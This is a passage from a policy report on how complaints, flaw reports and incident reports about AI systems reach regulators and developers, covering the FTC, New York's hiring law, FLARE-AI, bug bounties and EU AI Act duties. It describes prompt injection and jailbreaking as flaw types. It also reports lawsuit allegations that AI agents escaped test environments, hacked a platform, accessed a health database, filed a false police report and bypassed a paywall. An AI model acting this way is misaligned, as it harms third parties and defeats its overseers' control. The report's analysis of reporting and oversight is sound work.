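| GDPR, Article 77 | A person whose data is at issue, or a non-profit acting for them | An investigation, news within three months and access to a court | Applies |

### Consumer reports about chatbots in the United States

Anyone in the United States can report a company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC stores reports in a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, but it does not resolve them individually. Unlike the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it also does not forward them to the company for a response. Someone who reports a chatbot to the FTC will probably not learn the outcome.

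In October 2025 WIRED described 200 reports mentioning ChatGPT that the FTC had received between January 2023 and August 2025. Most concerned ordinary problems, such as difficulty cancelling a subscription. The seven that described delusions or other severe psychological harm all arrived between March and August 2025. Ranking the reports by how often each problem appeared would have put delusions near the bottom, although those seven were by far the most serious.

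In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they assess and limit the harm that companion chatbots could do to children and teenagers. Individual reports were probably only part of the reason, since bereaved parents had already sued and the press had covered their cases widely.

Organisations can give the FTC complaints that are closer to a legal case. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and more than 20 other groups asked the agency to investigate chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as therapists. The groups had collected conversations in which the bots claimed to hold professional licences. A false claim about a licence can be deceptive in itself, so the groups did not need to find an injured user.

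### New York City's hiring law

New York City gives job applicants a specific right to complain about hiring software, but hardly anyone has used that right. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

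New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, and saying they wanted to complain about a hiring tool. Only three of the 12 calls reached the right department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that in one call, staff suggested complaining to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and its website did not clearly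 explain how to file one.

Twelve calls are too few to establish a precise failure rate, but hotline failures are probably not the main reason for so few complaints. Even if only a quarter of real complaints got through, the two received would imply only about eight attempts in two years in a city with millions of workers, so most applicants with a reason to complain probably never tried.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, largely by examining published documents. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had published the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so even a well-founded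 complaint might have failed.

This review relied on outsiders, because the department took the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller's staff found further leads in discrimination cases and in complaints to the FTC. A regulator that receives few complaints can therefore look for leads in complaints made to other regulators.

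The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer filing instructions and better training. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, expect more structured enforcement. The department's refusals make a large improvement less likely, because better call handling helps only people who already know they have something to report.

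### Complaints about invisible decisions

On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, New York City's DCWP invites people to report an employer that used a hiring tool without the required bias audit. To report a violation, an applicant has to know that the employer used such a tool, that the law covers it, and that the audit is missing or out of date.

An applicant can rarely find out whether the law covers a tool. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. The employer makes that assessment privately. If it decides that recruiters give the output slightly less weight than an interview, it need not publish an audit or notify anyone.

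For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers might have broken the law, used no hiring software, or decided that the law did not cover their tools. Outsiders could not tell which, so an applicant who found no audit could not know whether there were grounds for a complaint.

European applicants will have to wait for a similar notice. Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this among the rights affected by the amendments, and for hiring tools the duty starts in December 2027. Until then, many applicants can complain about discrimination in general but have no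 reason to mention an algorithm, so the authority may question the recruiter without asking about the software.

Chatbots attract more complaints partly because their users know they are dealing with a machine and can save what it wrote. People assessed by hiring or credit software may not know it was used, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the software works well. To find out about problems with it, a regulator has to make sure people learn of its use, or inspect companies without waiting for a complaint.

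### Pooled cases and independently collected data

An organisation that collects individual reports can find a pattern that no one person could see alone. Dai and colleagues describe a hypothetical nonprofit that collects reports from a bank's loan applicants. Each person gives demographic details and says why they suspect discrimination. If the bank turns out to refuse financially healthy Black applicants unusually often, the nonprofit can gather evidence for a lawsuit.

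In 2020 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, sought to study YouTube's recommendation algorithm by releasing RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report videos they regretted watching and recorded how they had reached them. Over about ten months, volunteers in 91 countries reported 3,362 videos. YouTube had recommended 71% of these, and recommended videos were 40% more likely to prompt a report than videos people had searched for. YouTube later removed nearly 200 of the recommended videos, so some of them probably broke its rules.

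What counts as a regret is subjective, and people who install a Mozilla extension may be unusually critical of YouTube. Mozilla's next study depended less on opinion. It tested whether YouTube's controls let people avoid unwanted videos, using data from 22,722 volunteers:

1. The extension added a button to YouTube that people could press to reject a recommendation.
2. Mozilla randomly assigned each participant to a group. In most groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested". In a control group it sent nothing.
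3. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos to each group.

In Mozilla's study, YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations compared with the control group, while "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. If a single user had complained that the buttons did not seem to work, YouTube could have blamed chance or that person's viewing habits. Random assignment largely ruled out both explanations, and Mozilla did not need YouTube's permission or internal data.

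FairFare applies the same approach to ride-hailing apps. Researchers led by Dana Calacci built it with a drivers' union in Colorado to estimate the *take rate*, the share of the passenger's payment that the company keeps. This rate can vary widely from trip to trip, so a few bad fares from one driver cannot show how much the company usually keeps. The union and the researchers collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months.

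Organisers said the figures had helped to pass a 2024 Colorado law that requires the companies to disclose more about pay, though other campaigning may have mattered more. The 45 drivers in the sample were recruited through a union and may not work the same hours or areas as other drivers, and the large number of trips does not correct for this. But the drivers had a pay record to compare and an organisation that knew which legislators to approach, which a form on a regulator's website would not have given them.

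### Complaints and lawsuits by organised groups

Some evidence about how regulators treat organised groups comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. *Who speaks and who is heard?* (Correia de Carvalho and Griffin, 2026), a DSA Observatory study, examined how civil society takes part in this process. It drew on 21 interviews and a workshop with 14 people from advocacy groups, research, journalism and a content moderators' union.

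Participants thought lobbying the platforms achieved the least. They considered complaints to regulators cheaper and more flexible than lawsuits, but less powerful because they depended so much on the regulator's discretion. Even so, a representative of one digital rights group said complaints had probably been its most successful tactic and had led to small but concrete changes.

In February 2024, four organizations complained to the European Commission that LinkedIn allowed advertisers to target people using sensitive data. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information less than three weeks later, and in June the company stopped letting advertisers target European users based on their membership in LinkedIn groups. The complainants had legal expertise and knew whom to approach in Brussels, so an ordinary user's complaint would probably not get results as quickly.

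A court can order a change that a regulator has not pursued. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands choose a chronological feed as their default, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued. Court cases also attract press coverage and create legal risks for other companies. But they are expensive, and a loss can set a harmful precedent. Legal experts generally agree that groups cannot sue over the DSA's duties on systemic risk, because those duties are too flexible. Groups have to sue over a more precise rule instead.

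In November 2026, four US organisations filed a much broader lawsuit in a California state court. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They seek a court order rather than compensation, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* published by Platkin LLP, one of their law firms.

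The groups allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's protected test environments in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. They also allege that AI models accessed an Australian government health database, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. According to the complaint, the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations.

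California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue under it only if the practice caused them to lose money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. The four groups will probably have to show a similar diversion of staff time, which may be difficult if they would have campaigned against AI risks anyway.

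The lawsuit combines separate incidents that affected a library, a police force and a government database. No single victim would have had much reason to sue five companies. But the opening allegations rely heavily on news reports and the companies' own statements, so the groups, like many organisations with the power to challenge a problem, depend on others to discover it.

### Whom the groups represent

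A fair objection is that funded groups speak for some affected people and not for others. Most of the nonprofits in the DSA study rely on private donors. One participant from a well-connected free speech group said funders might decide the group had to work on generative AI, and added, "we can't pretend that we're totally independent". Another participant described a funder that paid for two coalitions with opposing positions.

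The way regulators consult outside groups adds to the imbalance. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin found that specialist digital rights groups, often based in or near Brussels, had the best access to officials. Organisations from southern and eastern Europe faced higher travel costs, and events were usually in English. The content moderators' union was not usually invited to consultations, although its members know how platforms apply their rules in practice. Several participants in the study thought the European Commission paid too little attention to online violence against women and transgender people.

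The demand for strong evidence can also exclude people. One interviewee said the Commission had told them it did not want "anecdotal evidence", but a small community group may have only its members' accounts. Large statistical studies can miss problems that affect speakers of one language or members of one minority. Joining a coalition gives a small group access to lawyers and officials, but it may have to adopt the larger members' priorities.

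The study is better evidence of how these barriers work than of how common they are. It drew on about 30 people, mostly with an interest in online hate speech and harassment, whom the researchers chose to represent different kinds of organisation. Some participants praised the Commission's efforts. The AI Act may also attract different groups from those in the study.

Complaints from civil society groups don't necessarily show what the public wants. The users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, for example, might oppose the restrictions that a safety group would seek on their behalf. There is still good reason to let groups complain, because without them regulators would hear mainly from people who know that an algorithm affected them and have the time to write about it. In New York City, relying on such people produced two complaints in two years.

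Groups also differ in how accountable they are to the people they represent. noyb acted for Holmen with his consent, which he could have withdrawn. The Colorado union worked with drivers who chose to share their data. The plaintiffs in the November 2026 lawsuit are acting in their own names, but an order against the companies would affect millions of users who never asked for one. A regulator can ask each group whose experiences it has collected and who pays for its work. It can also approach people whom no group represents, such as content moderators or rejected applicants, and treat a few detailed personal accounts as a reason to request data from the company, which can produce statistics that a small group cannot.

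## Flaw reports from users and researchers to AI developers

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system can report it directly to the developer. The developer usually decides whether it qualifies as a flaw, whether to pay for the report, and when the researcher may tell anyone else.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

Over about thirty years, security researchers and software companies have developed a routine called *coordinated disclosure*. The researcher reports a security hole to the company privately. The company confirms it and has a limited time, typically a few months, to repair it before the details become public. Customers then know to install the repair, and other engineers can avoid the same mistake. The delay keeps attackers from learning about the hole before it is repaired, and the time limit stops the company from putting off the repair indefinitely.

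If several companies' products share a flaw, a neutral coordinator can manage its disclosure. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, arranges a common embargo and publishes an advisory once they have released fixes.

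The routine seems to work. The FLARE-AI paper, by Longpre and colleagues, cites research that found outside disclosure greatly sped up companies' repairs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

### Why AI flaws fit the routine badly

The steps in an ordinary security report usually produce the same result every time and stop working once the flaw is repaired. A language model, however, can answer the same question differently on each attempt. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time. An engineer who tries the question ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60) and may close the report. Checking a repair takes more attempts. If the repair did nothing, the engineer would still see 20 safe answers in a row about a third of the time. Bringing the chance of seeing only safe answers below 5% would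 take 59 attempts.

Some companies set a threshold for how often a reported attack must work. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, covers, among other things, text planted by an attacker that takes over a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can quickly check reports that meet this threshold, but it excludes an attack that works 30% of the time, which could take over 300 of every 1,000 agents that encounter it.

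Companies also disagree about what a flaw is. Almost any company would want to know that one customer can read another's files, but whether a chatbot's rude, biased or false answer is a flaw depends on what its developer has promised or forbidden. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws, and they treated different kinds of flaws very differently.

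| Type of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that redirects a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

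ChatGPT's false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons was a hallucination. Most of the policies that mention hallucinations exclude them. To explain their exclusions, eight companies said that some problems had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that they could not reproduce the result. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a safeguard failure scores lower once other widely available tools offer the same capability, even if the model has not changed.

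The third difficulty is that one flaw can affect many companies' models. If the first company to repair it publishes the details, attackers may learn how to exploit the models that still have it. The researcher therefore has to find and notify every affected company, and persuade them to agree on a publication date.

Not every AI flaw needs special treatment. Piao and colleagues describe an opposing view, that a failure's result matters more than its cause. If an AI assistant leaks a customer's records, the company can handle it like any other data leak. Many companies seem to work this way already, since their policies nearly always accept flaws defined by a familiar security goal, according to the paper's figures. This approach fails mainly for harmful content, bias and falsehoods, which are also the problems ordinary users are most likely to notice.

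### Proposals for a common system

In 2025 more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed a disclosure system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. MIT News lists three measures:

- a standard report for AI flaws
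- infrastructure at large AI companies for outside researchers who disclose flaws
- a system for sharing reports between companies

The standard report would come with rules for good-faith testing, as Stanford HAI explained. A researcher who followed them would have permission to probe a company's models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a coordination centre that would tag each report and share it with organisations subscribed to those tags. Meta, for example, could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could receive every report of a flaw that affects cybersecurity.

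### Safe harbour for researchers

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies offer a legal safe harbour, under which they would not sue researchers, and a technical one, under which they would not suspend researchers' accounts. The technical safe harbour matters more for chatbots than for search engines, because researchers need an account to use most leading models and may rely on it for all their other work.

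The paper drew on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it shows what kinds of problems researchers face but not how common they are. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Other researchers, unsure of the rules, chose milder problems to study or shared their findings only with close contacts.

One objection is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or nonprofits vouch for people, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Someone at a well-known university would find it easier to get vouched for than an independent tester would, and an appeal helps only after the researcher has lost access.

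In early 2025, no major developer offered researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). Piao and colleagues found that, by August 2025, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had some kind of safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of other policies. But a clause may protect researchers less than they expect. Until May 2026, Anthropic (2026) promised not to take legal action against people who followed its disclosure policy, but kept the right to decide who had acted in good faith. The policy also excluded adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, so people who probed Claude had less clear protection than people who probed the company's website. Anthropic did invite reports of safeguard failures at a separate email address.

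HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard AI safe harbour in January 2026. According to CyberScoop, it builds partly on a US Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. It gives companies ready-made wording that covers AI testing, but adoption is voluntary.

### Bug bounties and unpaid channels

A *bug bounty* pays for valid reports, while an unpaid disclosure programme sets rules for reporting and sometimes offers credit or legal protection. Among the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid programme, 8% gave only a contact address and 36% had no public channel. Only 8% of large-model developers lacked one.

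Bounties bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than extra security work inside the company. Rewards for AI flaws vary widely. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that occur consistently, if the researcher also recommends a fix. A Google programme that opened in October 2025 pays up to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

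Someone who relies on bug bounties for income has good reason to look for the flaws that pay. Google's bounty programme excludes problems with the content of answers and asks people to report them through the product instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave did so, but received no acknowledgement and could not track what happened to a report.

Paid programmes may also require secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for failures of their safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. It is unclear whether those agreements allow a participant to tell a second developer about the same flaw. By contrast, Anthropic's unpaid programme for cybersecurity safeguards is open to anyone and requires no such agreement. Researchers can publish once they have settled the timing with the company, and can report the same flaw to its competitors.

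Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for change, and Gleave runs a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They accept that detailed instructions for defeating a safeguard should stay secret while the safeguard remains weak, but they object that the agreements can last indefinitely and also cover flaws the company has repaired. A company could pay for reports and still allow a general account of each flaw after repairing it.

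Companies can easily neglect unpaid channels. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a serious safeguard failure, at the address the company gave for such problems, and received only an automatic reply. The researcher had no contract to enforce and no outside body to appeal to. This single case does not show how the company treats reports in general.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

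For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 prominent reporting systems between July 2025 and January 2026. Four belonged to developers, with two at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Google. Three belonged to the security organisations CERT/CC, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and MITRE (a nonprofit). The other five came from Mozilla, three public databases of AI failures, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose entry was a proposed framework without a public form. Since the review, Anthropic has moved its reports to a bounty programme.

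Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They included 14 academics and nine people from companies that develop AI, but the team did not recruit a group of ordinary users. The study describes five problems.

People cannot find the right channel or learn what will happen after they use it. Of the 12 reporting systems, only those of Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database accept anonymous reports, while nine offer a route to publication. A researcher who fears losing an account, or who wants to publish, needs to know this before filing.

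Reporting systems also differ in which reports they accept and how they sort them. OpenAI's two channels overlap. Google defines four kinds of prompt-based attack, but its bounty covers only three. The databases use different categories of harm, so one organisation cannot easily add another's reports to its own records.

The forms range from seven fields at OpenAI's security bounty to 53 at MITRE, and between four and 20 fields are compulsory. Reporters wanted short forms, while the staff who receive reports wanted more detail. Even long forms often omit information an engineer needs. Most have a field for the model's name but no separate fields for its version or for whether the reporter used it through a website, another company's product or a direct software connection. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or plans to do so soon, although this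 largely determines how urgent a repair is.

The fourth problem is that reports may rarely reach other developers. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for passing reports to others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors. Some sharing may happen privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement between members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They want the Forum to publish how much the companies use the agreement.

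The evidence for some flaws is illegal. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a person who saves the picture or attaches it to a report may commit a crime, whatever their reason. A company's safe harbour cannot protect that person from prosecution. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this as part of its reporting process, though Google has a separate form for illegal content.

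### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source web form that covers any AI system. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the third answer is yes, the form gives the reporter guidance on contacting the proper authorities and blocks the ordinary submission. Some child-safety experts had recommended also letting the reporter file a version that named the model but left out all illegal material. Blocking the report is safer for the reporter, but the developer may have to wait for the authorities to pass on the warning.

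The other two answers determine whether the reporter files a hazard, vulnerability, incident or security incident report, and the form then shows only the questions relevant to that type. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. Contact details are optional. Reporters can answer "unknown" when they cannot identify a model, and definitions appear when they hover over a technical term.

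Several features of the form came from the consultation. Researchers observed that flattery by a chatbot may do little harm to one person but a great deal across millions of users, so the form asks separately about severity for individuals and for society. The team also changed the heading "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations", because the original could sound like an admission by the reporter.

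The form turns the answers into a file with standard labels for details such as the model, its version and the type of harm. A recipient's software can sort the file or convert it to another format without anyone retyping it. The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone, since FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default. If the reporter wants to send it, the form suggests recipients based on the answers, and the reporter chooses among developers, security coordinators and incident databases.

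If no one keeps a central copy of the reports, attackers have no single store of unrepaired flaws to break into. However, each additional recipient could leak the report. For a dangerous flaw, the reporter may do better to send full details only to the developers and a security coordinator, and give the public databases a summary after the repair.

Much of the delivery system is unfinished. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describing it as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For reports to anyone else, the system produced a file and a list of suggested recipients.

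### One flaw in three companies' models

Suppose a pharmacist finds that chatbots from three companies often omit a standard warning about combining two common medicines when people ask in Swahili. She asks each chatbot 40 times, and each leaves out the warning in about 12 answers. She doesn't know of anyone who has been harmed.

Through today's channels, she might have to report the problem to each of the three companies separately. The first company's bounty excludes the content of answers, so she uses the feedback button and hears nothing. She emails the second company, where an engineer tries the question three times, sees the warning each time, and closes the report. If the model omits the warning 30% of the time, this would happen in about a third of such checks (0.7^3 ≈ 0.34). The third company accepts the report under a confidentiality agreement and repairs its model in six weeks.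 She is then unsure whether she may tell the other two that a repair is possible, and their models still sometimes omit the warning.

With FLARE-AI, she would answer no to all three opening questions and file one hazard report. She would name all three models and their versions, describe the answer she expected, and state that the failure occurred in 12 of 40 attempts. The second company's engineer would know from this that three attempts were too few. She would save time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations can take a day or more. In the demonstration version, she might still have to send the file to some of the companies herself.

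The first company could still decide that the problem was outside its scope. A coordinator might not step in either, because FLARE-AI directs security vulnerabilities to CERT/CC, and a missing warning is not a security vulnerability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports on a common scale, notify every affected company and set a limited embargo. It would handle failures of safeguards against misuse, so the pharmacist would need a clearinghouse with a wider scope.

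The usual embargo also makes less sense here. Secrecy protects users when a flaw can hurt them only after an attacker learns about it. A patient can miss the warning without anyone attacking these chatbots, so early publication would help patients and give attackers almost nothing. A disclosure system for AI probably needs at least two timetables, with a short delay or none for hazards that ordinary use can trigger.

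Longpre and colleagues have not shown that FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They asked security researchers to use the form to report flaws the researchers had already found, and corrected its unclear terms and missing options. This tested whether experts could use the form, but not whether a pharmacist would find it or what a developer would do with her report. They leave its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. A trial could randomly assign newly found flaws to FLARE-AI or to existing channels, then compare how many reached every affected company and how long each repair took.

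### Public incident databases

A person who reports a flaw may also want the public to know about it. The AI Incident Database collects news stories and other public reports, and its editors group those that concern the same event. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated", and record possible future harms separately as "issues". By 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents based on over 3,000 reports (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor covers similar public reports but collects them differently.

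Developers can learn from these collections that a certain kind of failure has happened before. The totals don't measure how often AI systems fail, partly because editors must decide what counts as one event. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record this as one incident or as one for each family. Paeth and colleagues describe similar difficulties with a translation tool that repeats the same biased error for many users, and with recommendation systems whose harm is spread thinly across society. The database can treat near-identical cases as "variants" of a known incident.

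A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of users or conversations. Suppose a database lists 50 incidents for a chatbot with 500 million users and five for one with five million. The second chatbot has a tenth as many incidents but ten times as many per user. Even that comparison is fair only if journalists cover both products equally well, and they probably pay more attention to the famous one. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI, the number of listed incidents could rise sharply without any change in the systems.

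Publicity also affects which kinds of failure appear in the database. Piao and colleagues compared companies' policies with 320 of its incidents and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies focused on technical security. The mismatch is probably real, but the comparison may exaggerate it, because anyone can send a newspaper a screenshot of an offensive answer, whereas a security flaw that a company repairs quietly may never become public.

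A bill in Congress would create an official US database. Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary reporting programme. It would also support common definitions and technical standards, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. These would make reports easier to compare. To calculate failure rates, the institute would also need companies to disclose usage figures for each system, and it would need an estimate of how many failures go unreported.

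## Incident reports from business customers and developers to authorities

A business that uses an AI system often sees a failure before the developer does, but usually can't tell what caused it. The developer could find the cause but may never hear about the failure. Incident-reporting laws require one or both of them to report the failure to an authority.

### Duties along the EU supply chain

Suppose a hospital in the EU uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency. The software ranks a man with chest pain too low, and he dies in the waiting room. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The hospital is the deployer and the software vendor is the provider.

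Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the software according to the vendor's instructions. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If staff have reason to think the software is dangerous even when they follow the instructions, the hospital must also stop using it.

Article 72 requires the vendor to actively collect and analyse data on the software's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from customers, even if no one has complained.

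Article 73 requires the vendor to report a serious incident to the authority as soon as it finds a link with the software, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadlines range from two to 15 days, as the law firm Jones Walker summarises:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a breach that harms people across several member states
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

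These periods can start when the hospital becomes aware of the incident, even if the vendor does not yet know about it. If the hospital took eight days to tell the vendor about the death, the vendor might have only two days left.

Few vendors could establish the cause of a death that quickly, so the Act allows an incomplete first report. On the European Commission's draft form, vendors describe what went wrong and the likely cause, but leave the definitive cause for the final report, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The paper suggests leaving other details that are hard to assess early, such as the number of users harmed, for a follow-up.

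If EU law also treats the triage software as a medical device, the vendor reports the death under the medical device rules and files a report under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers report to the AI Office if it supervises their high-risk systems. The office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the incident happened.

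A private hospital that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But Article 73 is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry this maximum, so each member state sets the fine for a vendor that fails to report. The omnibus changed this only for systems under the AI Office, which can impose fines at that level for any breach of the Act.

### When the EU duties start

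These duties do not clearly bind the hospital or the vendor today. The omnibus postponed Article 26 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as triage and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But, as with Article 86, a vendor could argue that it has no high-risk system, and so nothing to report, until the classification rules apply.

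Some vendors may never have to report incidents, because the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market also covers the reporting duty in Article 73. A vendor whose triage software went on sale in 2026 and never changed significantly could leave a death in 2029 unreported.

Guidance is also late. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version of the European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents to apply from August 2026. In its later omnibus proposal, the Commission still listed this guidance as under preparation. Its guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, which would give vendors of Annex III systems three months with it before their main duties begin.

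Article 55, which is already in force, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Businesses that use these models have no equivalent duty, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out, although they may be the first to see the harm.

### Complaints about a model developer

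The triage vendor may have built its software on another company's general-purpose model. If an update to that model changes how the software ranks patients, the vendor may need information that only the model's developer has.

Article 89 gives such downstream providers the right to complain to the AI Office about a model developer. The complaint must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and explain which rules the developer broke. For example, the vendor could allege that the developer failed to provide the documentation on the model's capabilities and limits that the Act requires. This right has applied since August 2026.

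The hospital only uses the finished software, so it can't complain under Article 89, but it can complain under Article 85 like anyone else. Article 89 sets no deadline for a reply. A vendor that depends on one developer's model may also hesitate to complain about that developer.

### Where reports get lost

Staff may not connect a harm to the AI system. An expert quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* said many hospitals have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system. Staff may report a delay in treatment without mentioning that software set the order of the queue.

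Even if staff suspect the software, the hospital may not have the records it needs to check. Article 26 will require deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. When the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the logs.

Six months of logs can also be too little to reveal discrimination. Suppose an employer's hiring tool recommends 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, and the employer receives five Black and 50 white applicants a month. The difference would reach statistical significance after about ten months, with a z-score of 2.05. An employer that kept only the last six months of logs would get a z-score of about 1.6 and might conclude that it had no incident to report.

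The developer, by contrast, may see that the software gave a patient low priority but not that the patient died. As with AI scribes, the people present know what the record leaves out. A developer that has agreed not to retain a customer's data may have nothing to investigate.

The omnibus addresses part of this problem. When a business changes a system so much that it becomes the new provider, the original provider must give the business technical access and explain the system's known limitations and failure modes. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

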